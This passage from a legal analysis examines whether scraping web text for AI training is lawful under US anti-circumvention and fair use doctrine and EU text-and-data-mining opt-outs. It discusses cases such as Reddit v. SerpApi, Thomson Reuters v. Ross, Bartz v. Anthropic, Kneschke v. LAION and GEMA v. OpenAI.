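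The ruling covers only section 1201. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports a database search that found 17 American cases mentioning robots.txt or its equivalents, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether crawlers must obey it. Trespass to chattels and the hacking statute have their own tests. Goldman thinks Stein's reasoning casts a little doubt on treating robots.txt as one of the "gates" in Van Buren, and says that a scraper should cite that reasoning. The file by itself is unlikely to form a contract, because it offers nothing that a visitor accepts. It might still help prove that an operator whose crawler fetched it knew the owner objected. Ziff Davis also kept its main claim, that OpenAI infringed copyright by training on its articles, which OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss.

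### SearchGuard in two courts

Google introduced an anti-bot system called SearchGuard in January 2025. When Google doesn't recognise the source of a search request, it sends back code. An ordinary browser runs the code and returns information about itself, usually without the user noticing, and Google then shows the results. Software that sends searches in bulk typically fails this check and gets no results.

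SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, sells search results to customers such as Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity. Its founder has described its method as "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses", which Google takes for normal users. Google alleges that SerpApi also solves an anti-bot challenge once and passes the solution to machines around the world. Reddit sued in October 2025 because SerpApi's search results include text from its forums, and Google sued in December. Reddit alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that SerpApi and two other scraping companies collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. According to PPC Land, data that Reddit later obtained from Google attribute over 1.8 billion of those pages to SerpApi.

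Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's suit on 20 July 2026. Masnick (2026) quotes her reasoning in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and Google had not claimed copyright in its results pages, which are compilations of public information. She permanently dismissed the claims over pages with no copyrighted content. Other results include copyrighted material that Google licenses, such as photographs in the information boxes it calls Knowledge Panels. Those claims failed because Google had not alleged facts showing that it ran SearchGuard "with the authority of the copyright owner". A photographer who lets Google display a picture has not necessarily asked Google to restrict access to it. She let Google try again on the claims over licensed material.

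Google did win several points that will help other plaintiffs. The judge held that a company does not have to own the copyright to sue, because the DMCA gives a claim to anyone injured by a violation. The judge also held that Google had adequately alleged circumvention.

Eleven days later Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, let most of Reddit's DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, the defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor may read. Engelmayer replied that SearchGuard distinguishes between people and machines, much as a door with facial recognition might open only for a home's residents. He thought it plausible that some Reddit snippets are original enough for copyright, since they run to several sentences. He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented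 SearchGuard, even though it used SerpApi's tool, because it set the parameters and ran the queries. He did not decide whether the law requires a connection between circumvention and copyright infringement, because he thought Reddit had alleged one anyway.

The judge dismissed the claim under section 1201(b). SearchGuard controls who gets the text but doesn't limit what they do with it afterwards, so it is an access control, not a copy control.

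Reddit succeeded on authorisation, where Google had failed. Reddit's users own most of its posts, so permission to protect them has to pass from the users to Reddit and then to Google. Engelmayer found both steps plausible, relying on the rights users grant in Reddit's user agreement and on Reddit's partnership agreement with Google. He held that owners need only authorise protective measures in general, not SearchGuard specifically. He distinguished Google's case because Google had said only that it had licences, while Reddit had described restrictions on use and duties to prevent unauthorised access.

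Google then described its licences. Its amended complaint of 10 August, which PPC Land summarises, named four sources of authority:

- an unnamed "prominent licensing partner", whose contract requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect millions of works
- an unnamed content provider, whose material Google must keep third parties from downloading
- Reddit, whose licence tells Google not to let third parties extract and commercialise its content, and which had specifically asked for technical measures against scrapers
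- Google's own Privacy Policy, which promises to protect what users upload

On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that she called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory", held that the Reddit licence did not show that owners had authorised SearchGuard, and found that the Privacy Policy did not amount to permission from anyone. She also accepted that owners can give permission without a written contract. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. Google had until 30 November to file a third version or lose the case for good, and it is not clear whether it filed one.

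Google has now relied on its Reddit licence and lost, so it is harder to argue that the two judges differed only because one complaint had more detail, as seemed to be the case in July. Perhaps Google's complaint still didn't show that users had given Reddit the necessary permission, which Reddit could show from its own user agreement. Or the judges may disagree about how explicit an owner's permission must be. An appeals court may have to settle the question.

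SerpApi filed counterclaims against Reddit on 28 August. It argues that Reddit's users direct Reddit to distribute their posts freely, and that Reddit has violated this direction since July 2024 by blocking every search engine except Google (MLex, *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case*, 2026). If users did ask for wide distribution, they are less likely to have authorised Google to stop everyone else from collecting their posts automatically.

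### YouTube's rolling cipher

Anyone can watch most YouTube videos, but YouTube tries to stop people from downloading the files. Its "rolling cipher" scrambles part of the address a program would need to fetch a video. YouTube's own player unscrambles it, and YouTube keeps changing the code. Tools called stream rippers work out the address and save the file. AI developers want these files to train models that generate music and video, and the speech in them can also become training text.

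In Cordova v. Huneault, one YouTube creator sued another over clips used in reaction videos. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, in California, held that YouTube's cipher can be an access control even though the public can watch the videos for free, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026).

Record companies have since used the same theory against AI music generators. On 15 April 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in New York, refused to dismiss Sony Music's claim that Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio, had ripped songs from YouTube for training. Loeb & Loeb summarise what appears to be the same order under the name UMG v. Uncharted Labs. Udio argued that the cipher was only a copy control, which it could lawfully defeat. Hellerstein relied on the DVD cases, in which courts had held that encryption controls access because buyers may watch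 a film only on a licensed player. Udio replied that YouTube's system works differently, and he left that question until the parties produced evidence. The Second Circuit is expected to rule on the same issue in a case called Yout, and its ruling would bind him. In a footnote he invited the parties to alert him to that ruling, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026) notes.

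In August Judge Saylor, in Massachusetts, allowed similar claims against Suno, another music generator, in suits by UMG and by a plaintiff named Justice.

Video creators have brought the largest group of cases. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, and two golf channels have filed similar suits against Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance, Snap, Apple, Amazon and OpenAI. They say the companies used automated downloaders and rotated their IP addresses to avoid detection. On 19 August a California judge refused to dismiss the suit against Snap. By the plaintiffs' account, the judge accepted that five YouTube measures could plausibly be access controls: the cipher, blocks and limits on suspicious IP addresses, short-lived links, CAPTCHAs, and tokens that show a request comes from an authorised player.

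In its motion to dismiss, due for a hearing on 17 December 2026, OpenAI argues that a video open to public streaming has no access control, and that YouTube's measures only hinder copying. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026) replies that the measures run every time anyone plays a video, and that permission to watch does not include permission to download the file. Apple and Amazon have also asked for dismissal. Nvidia's motion was scheduled for a hearing in May, but there seems to be no ruling yet in that case or in the suits against Meta and ByteDance.

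The creators' argument depends on the difference between watching a video and having its file. Ordinary web text has no such difference, because the browser must receive the words to display them, and a reader can then copy them. The YouTube rulings therefore help a newspaper less than Engelmayer's ruling does, which treats the decision whether to send the page as the point of control.

### Why owners have reason to build barriers

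Suppose a scraper takes 10,000 articles from the local newspaper. If only robots.txt stood in its way, the newspaper has no section 1201 claim under Stein's reasoning. If the scraper disguised itself to get past an anti-bot test on every page, the newspaper has a plausible claim, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each article counts separately, the minimum would be $2 million. Because the newspaper wrote the articles, it can easily show the copyright owner's authority, as PPC Land observes. The creators also argue that it could bring the claim without registering its copyrights, which American owners must ordinarily do before suing for infringement.

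SerpApi calculates from Google's own count that the minimum damages against it would exceed $7 trillion, though it reportedly earns a few million dollars a year. Google says this mismatch is why it wants an injunction. But the threat of such damages would frighten a large AI developer, which has the money to pay a smaller award.

Forums have to do more than newspapers because their users own the posts. If Engelmayer's view prevails, a clause in the user agreement that lets the site and its partners protect the posts may be enough. Lawyers can add one cheaply, so many platforms will probably do so.

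Section 1201 gives the barrier extra legal force only against scrapers that evade it, and possibly against the companies that direct them. If GPTBot gives its name and the newspaper's software blocks it, OpenAI has circumvented nothing. A developer that buys a finished dataset from a disguised scraper is further removed from the evasion than Perplexity was, and Engelmayer's ruling doesn't decide whether the developer would be liable.

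### The objection that public pages become private

Masnick argues that scraping an open website should never count as circumvention, whatever software the owner uses to block it, and that barriers aimed at AI companies also lock out everyone else. Search Engine Journal points out that Google's theory would let any platform that shows some licensed material use the DMCA to block automated access to publicly visible pages. Gonzalez Rogers has limited this by excluding pages with no copyrighted content, but few pages have none. The newspaper's report on the bridge mixes the date with the reporter's own sentences, so a scraper collecting only the date must get past the same barrier, which gives the newspaper practical control over a fact.

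Engelmayer's comparison with a locked home also seems weak. A locked home keeps strangers out, whereas any stranger with an ordinary browser can open Google's results pages. A person could hire a hundred typists to copy out the pages without circumventing anything. If a machine doing the same job breaks the law, the barrier regulates the speed and scale of copying more than access. That makes it look rather like a copy control, although it doesn't stop the typists from copying. But under the statute, the only question is whether a visitor must go through a process to reach the work, and a request that fails SearchGuard's test does not reach it. On the wording alone, Engelmayer's position is stronger.

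Owners' best reply to the wider objection is that anti-bot systems may be better for readers than the alternative. A newspaper that can't keep disguised scrapers off a public page can put the page behind a login, which shuts out casual readers too, while an anti-bot test leaves it open to people. But the test can also shut out archives, researchers and new search engines that can't afford a licence, and Reddit's preference for Google suggests that owners won't always give them access.

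Unless courts accept fair use as a defence to circumvention, a developer could be liable for bypassing an anti-bot system to get an article even if the law allowed it to train on that article.

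## Does American copyright law allow training on scraped text?

Training on scraped text requires copying it, and copyright gives a newspaper the exclusive right to copy its articles. A developer without a licence therefore needs a defence, which in the United States is nearly always fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defence for language models trained on books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected it for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's text. No appeals court seems to have ruled yet on a model that generates text.

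### The four factors

The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors, and the developer has to show that on balance they favour it:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect on the work's value or potential market

The newspaper's article about the bridge is mostly factual, and copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction, so the nature of the work slightly favors the developer. Copying the whole article weighs against the developer, but judges often accept complete copying if the purpose requires it and the public never sees the copy. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the Second Circuit let Google scan millions of entire books because its search tool showed readers only snippets. The nature of the work and the amount copied seldom decide a training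 case.

The purpose of the use and its effect on the market usually matter most in fair use cases. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original work. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), when it held that adding a new style or meaning may not be enough if the user sells the result for much the same purpose as the original. To assess market effect, judges ask whether the use deprives the owner of sales or licence fees that copyright entitles the owner to expect.

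### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not under copyright. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to the law firm Finnegan.

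Ross then paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant, to teach the program which passages answer a question well. The memo writers took thousands of their questions from headnotes. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross was therefore using the editors' judgement about which passage answers which question, as well as their sentences.

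The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found 2,243 headnotes that any reasonable juror would have to conclude the memo writers had copied. In 2023 he had left fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). According to the law firm Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects*, he found that two fair use factors, the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken, favoured Ross, but he gave more weight to purpose and market effect, which favoured Thomson Reuters.

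The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

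Ross's best argument was that it had only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to anyone. The judges called training an "intermediate step" towards a product that did much the same job as Westlaw, and considered the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). On the market, they noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI tools on the headnotes, and found that a market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", as quoted by Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market.

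The licensing market bears on only one of the four fair use factors, and the court relied on the direct competition and the similar purpose when it summarized its holding. Mills therefore goes too far in concluding that training can't be fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

The court also limited its ruling to systems like Ross's, which returned passages from existing opinions and couldn't write anything new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges "went out of [their] way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative cases almost at once.

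Advocacy groups disagree about the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for doing "a disservice to fair use" and for getting merger wrong. Merger is the rule that if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them, because otherwise the first writer would own the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is a good candidate for merger, especially since Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the judge's language. The Third Circuit relied instead on the editors' choices about which point to state and how much background to include. The dispute matters less for ordinary web text, since a reporter can write about a bridge in many ways.

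*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the decision also threatens companies sued over generative AI. The worry is fair if other courts also consider what the finished product does, not just how it was trained. But a general chatbot has many uses, and a judge would have to decide which one counts. Summarising this week's council meeting is close to what a newspaper does, while translating an email is not. The decision therefore seems most dangerous for specialised products, such as a medical assistant trained on the medical reference site it is meant to replace.

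The Third Circuit is not hostile to fair use in general. In April 2026, in ASTM v. UpCodes, it held that a website had probably made fair use of copyrighted technical standards by republishing them word for word, because legislators had written them into building codes and the site was telling people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the standards body had failed to prove harm to its market, whereas Thomson Reuters had stronger evidence. Ross has asked the full court to rehear its case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

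### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

The two California rulings came within days of each other, and both involved language models and pirated books. Judge Alsup, who had ruled for the scraper in X v. Bright Data, decided Bartz v. Anthropic. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training was fair use because the model learned from the books to write something different, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had only changed their format, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic could have bought those books, and it kept them even when it had decided not to train on them.

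Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from similar libraries. Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose, training, which he found highly transformative, and did not treat them as a separate wrong. The ruling did not cover a separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them.

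The judges disagreed most about competition from the models' own writing. Chhabria thought a model could flood the market with cheap novels or biographies and so reduce sales of human-written ones, even if its output copied nobody's text. He expected plaintiffs to win many future cases with this theory, called market dilution, but the thirteen authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. Alsup had rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce competing books.

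| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fair use | Fair use, on the evidence these authors gave |
| Pirated copies | A separate use, and not a fair one | Part of the training, judged with it |
| Competing works written by the model | Not a harm that copyright prevents | Possibly decisive, if authors can prove it |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count | Do not count |

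Dilution would probably affect the market for romance novels more than the market for news. A model can write a passable romance novel without reading any new ones, but it can't report yesterday's council vote unless somebody supplies the news. Newspapers have a stronger complaint about retrieval, which lets a chatbot report that news from the newspaper's own page.

Anthropic settled Bartz for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 books. According to Mills, the court gave final approval in July 2026, and the terms require Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The settlement resolves past claims about those files, but it doesn't license future training or require Anthropic to withdraw any model. Because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit won't review Alsup's ruling on training, which other judges may follow or ignore.

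### When a lost licence fee counts

Counting lost licence fees as market harm can be circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of the fee the owner would have charged, so if every such fee counted, the market factor would always go against the copier. Courts avoid this by counting fees only in some markets. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the Second Circuit limited them to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It counted the fees lost when an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles, because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house.

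The same court added an exception in Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006), a case about concert posters reproduced in a history of the Grateful Dead. If a use is transformative, the copyright owner can't defeat a fair use defence simply by offering to sell licences for that use. That probably explains why courts treated lost licensing fees differently in the training cases. Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative and disregarded the fees, while the Third Circuit found Ross's use barely transformative and counted them. An existing licensing market therefore weakens a fair use defence most when the copying is not clearly transformative.

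Developers may be creating some of this evidence. A company that buys a newspaper's archive to avoid a lawsuit helps to show that newspapers can sell such licences, and the next newspaper can use the deal against a developer that did not pay. Sag (2026), a copyright scholar who supported Ross's side in an earlier brief, thinks the licensing market will stay narrow. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, he accepts that a market is developing for concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, but argues that nobody could license the trillions of tokens a leading model needs from so many owners.

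If he is right, judges who count lost fees would protect the web unevenly. A large newspaper group could point to real buyers, but someone who wrote about the bridge on a hobby site in 2009 could not, even though both own their text. Developers would then have to pay for the text that is easiest to license and could keep taking the rest for free.

### The New York Times and the Justice Department

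The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now before Judge Stein in Manhattan, along with similar suits by other publishers and authors. Microsoft asked him in early September 2026 to rule that training is fair use. In late October the news organisations opposed Microsoft's and OpenAI's arguments, saying that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had not ruled by 2 November and that the publishers claim that 10.8 million works were infringed. Statutory damages start at $750 a work, so the minimum would exceed $8 billion if each work counted separately.

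Judge Stein's court is in the Second Circuit, so he must follow both Texaco and the Google Books ruling, which gives each side a precedent to use. Publishers can cite Texaco and show that news organisations already license their archives to AI companies. OpenAI can compare training to Google's scanning, although Google's tool sent readers towards books, whereas a chatbot may replace a visit to the newspaper.

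On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department supported OpenAI on training in a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case to which it is not a party. It repeated Alsup's description of training as "spectacularly" transformative and argued that a model uses articles to learn statistical patterns in language, not to pass on what the reporters wrote. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the department rejected dilution as "deeply flawed" because courts should judge training and outputs as separate uses, and because a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright recognises. A chatbot's reproduction of an article could still infringe, even if the training did not.

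Sag agrees with most of this and points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution were not necessary to his decision, since Meta won. But separating training from outputs is harder to reconcile with the Ross case, where the judges assessed training by looking at the product it served. Thomson Reuters had told the Third Circuit that the department's statement did not help Ross, and the court ruled against Ross four weeks after the department filed it.

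The department also argues that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*) and that only the largest could afford the fees, leaving them with an oligopoly. Cost alone is a weak reason to allow unlicensed training, since developers also pay for chips and electricity. The difficulty of finding and paying millions of copyright owners is a better reason, but it applies much less to a publisher that is already in court with a price in mind.

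Stein is free to disregard the statement, and it may not represent a settled government view. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the filing surprised key agencies. The US Copyright Office had earlier endorsed the dilution theory. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position in a brief it asked to file on 29 October. Rijo reports that the foundation argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

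### Does scraping count as unlawful acquisition?

Alsup found that training could be lawful but that the way Anthropic got some of its books was not. This is a problem for scrapers, because a newspaper might argue that an article scraped in breach of its terms, or by getting around a technical barrier, is like a pirated book. No court seems to have ruled on this argument for web text. It may come up in a suit that Canadian news publishers filed against Anthropic on 19 October 2026. According to Mills, they allege that the company scraped their sites in breach of their terms and got around technical protections.

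The comparison with pirated books looks weak for a page that anyone may open. Anthropic got infringing copies from pirate libraries when the books were on sale elsewhere, whereas the newspaper's own server sends the bridge article free to anyone who requests it. Breaking the site's terms may be a breach of contract, but it isn't automatically copyright infringement. In MDY v. Blizzard, the Ninth Circuit held that a licensee who breaks a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves a right that copyright reserves to the owner.

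A newspaper's terms could let visitors copy its pages only to read them. The scraper would then have copied without permission, but people need fair use only when they lack permission. The Supreme Court held in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994) that a user who is refused permission can still rely on the defence. Alsup's objection to X's terms would also apply if a newspaper could cancel fair use through its terms.

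Taking articles from behind a paywall is much closer to Bartz, since the newspaper sells them and the developer takes them without paying. Bypassing an anti-bot test on a free page is a harder case. It may violate section 1201, but that section leaves defences to infringement, "including fair use", unaffected, so bypassing the test does not necessarily make the copying unlawful.

A judge might still hold the evasion against the developer as bad faith. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), the Supreme Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs against fair use. In Google v. Oracle (2021), however, the Court doubted that bad faith matters to fair use at all.

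Developers may have more to fear from Alsup's objection to keeping a permanent library. Many keep scraped pages for years, including ones they filtered out of a particular corpus, and reuse them for later models. They can say they got these copies from the owner's server, so they have a better case than Anthropic had. But if a page was never going to be used for training, the transformative purpose of training doesn't obviously excuse keeping it.

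The Bartz settlement suggests that if a court treated scraping as unlawful acquisition, developers would pay for old copies and delete them but keep using models already trained on the text. Any change in what models know would come later, as developers left such text out of new training data or bought it.

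## What can a rightholder refuse under European law and elsewhere?

In the United States, a newspaper that objects to AI training has to sue and hope that a judge rejects the fair use defence. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for automated analysis, but lets copyright owners refuse commercial users. European courts have since had to work out what counts as refusing, and whether the directive permits training a chatbot as a form of automated analysis.

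### Research mining and commercial mining

The directive permits text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" that generates information, such as patterns and trends, from digital text and data. The definition predates ChatGPT, and a typical use at the time was a program that searched thousands of medical papers for links between drugs and diseases.

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works they can lawfully access for scientific research. Rightholders can't refuse, and a contract term that forbids such mining has no effect. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone else and to any purpose, but only if rightholders haven't "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

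If the newspaper publishes its bridge article without any reservation, a company may copy it to train a commercial model and owes the newspaper nothing. If the newspaper's robots.txt already disallows the company's crawler, the exception doesn't apply and the company needs a licence. A university may mine the article for research in both cases. In Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, a claim based on the same kind of file failed because the file had to control access under American law, but in Europe it only has to withdraw permission.

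The directive lets miners keep copies for as long as the mining requires, but doesn't specify what happens to those copies if the owner later refuses. An owner who adds a robots.txt rule today may therefore have little control over a corpus collected in 2023.

### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). LAION, a German non-profit, had downloaded the picture from a stock-photo agency's site in 2021 and used an existing model to check that the caption matched it. The agency's terms forbade automated downloading, but in ordinary English on a page written for people.

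In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, so the refusal made no difference. The judges nevertheless suggested that a refusal written in ordinary words may count as machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand it. *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, a commentary on the ruling, adds that they thought the photographer could rely on a refusal made by the agency. If other courts agree, a forum could presumably refuse mining on behalf of the users who own its posts, provided its agreement with them allows this.

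In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, but on both exceptions. It held that the agency had not validly reserved its rights. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), a refusal is valid only if a program can interpret it well enough to leave the work out automatically. The court applied this test to the technology of 2021, when ordinary crawlers could not interpret a contract. The agency's terms also didn't mention data mining, so a program would have had to infer that they covered it.

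Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025, and this seems justified. Common Crawl's latest archive covers about 41 million hosts. If each had 5,000 words of terms, a model would have to process some 200 billion words, which is little compared with the trillions of tokens used in training. Accuracy is a bigger difficulty. LAION argued that programs must be able to find and classify a refusal without misreading it. A ban on "automated access", for example, might be aimed at hackers, price-comparison sites or AI developers.

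The case was about preparing a dataset. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the appeal court saw no need to decide whether the commercial exception also covers the later training of generative models. The title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* therefore overstates the ruling.

Other national courts have disagreed about the form a reservation must take. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required one that automated systems can in practice detect and process, while in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban stated in a policy on a public web page. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported afterwards that the court seemed ready to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and Zeitgeistish gives 17 December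 as the date of the German court's decision. A referral would probably delay an answer by a year or two.

Until then, under the Hamburg appeal court's approach, a newspaper that relies only on its terms risks leaving its articles open to commercial mining while believing that it has refused. Under the Danish approach, a developer may infringe copyright because its crawler never parsed a sentence in those terms. Adding a robots.txt rule takes the newspaper almost no effort and avoids most of the dispute.

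### Does the exception cover training a chatbot?

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. GEMA said that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced them largely intact in reply to simple requests. According to PwC's summary of the defence, OpenAI said that its models store no specific training texts and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole. OpenAI also argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce, and that the mining exception would excuse any copying.

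In November 2025 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. It held that a memorised text is a copy because people can extract it from the model, even if nobody can identify the parameters that store it. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling a corpus, but they did not extend it to the copies that training leaves inside the model, because those do more than prepare for analysis. They also held OpenAI liable for the output, although that might change if a user deliberately provoked it. The case has gone to appeal.

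A week earlier, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image generator that doesn't store its training pictures isn't an infringing copy of them. The two rulings may differ partly because GEMA could show the judges whole passages of lyrics.

The Munich ruling doesn't depend on an opt-out, so a songwriter who never reserved any rights could rely on it. But it would seldom help the newspaper, since a model is much less likely to memorise one article about a bridge than a popular lyric. A developer can also respond by removing duplicates from the training data and blocking long quotations in output, which would leave most of the model's knowledge of songs unchanged.

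The EU's highest court is considering this question in Like Company v. Google. Like Company runs an advertising-funded Hungarian site about Lake Balaton, which published an article saying that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Google's Gemini for a summary, it described a pool 25 metres long and objections from critics, neither of which was in the article. The company sued under a special EU right that lets press publishers control online uses of their publications, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court in April 2025. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the referral "factually murky" and urged caution.

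On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it refuse to answer the two questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He also thought that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. He still gave his view that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works. This is the most senior opinion on the point so far, but it doesn't bind the judges. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also warned that on hypothetical matters he would "sometimes express a provisional view only".

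Szpunar also set limits on developers, who may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protections, and who must respect opt-outs. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to refuse, and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. On that view, the Hamburg result would still hold for 2021 but would be doubtful today. A developer that gets around an anti-bot system would lose the mining exception on Szpunar's reading, whereas under American copyright law it may still argue fair use.

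Szpunar thinks retrieval can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Publishers have no monopoly on the news, so Gemini may report that the bridge opened in 1931. He rejected Google's argument that putting an article online for free implies consent to this use. He thought the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe, which seems sensible, since Gemini invented most of it. The judges are deliberating and have not set a date for their ruling.

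Szpunar and the Munich judges disagree less than the headlines might suggest, because training as such could fall under the exception while a text that the model can recite does not.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

An opt-out only helps an owner who can show that a developer ignored it, so the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also makes respecting opt-outs a regulatory duty. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and honour opt-outs made under Article 4 of the directive. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

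The AI Act's preamble says that a company's copyright policy should apply wherever it trains its models. Most large models come from the United States, where developers rely on fair use, and few companies would train a separate model just for Europe. If companies take this duty seriously, a refusal by a newspaper in Lyon could change the model that people use in Ohio. But a preamble has less legal force than an article, and copyright is territorial, so the newspaper might not be able to sue over copies made on a server in Virginia.

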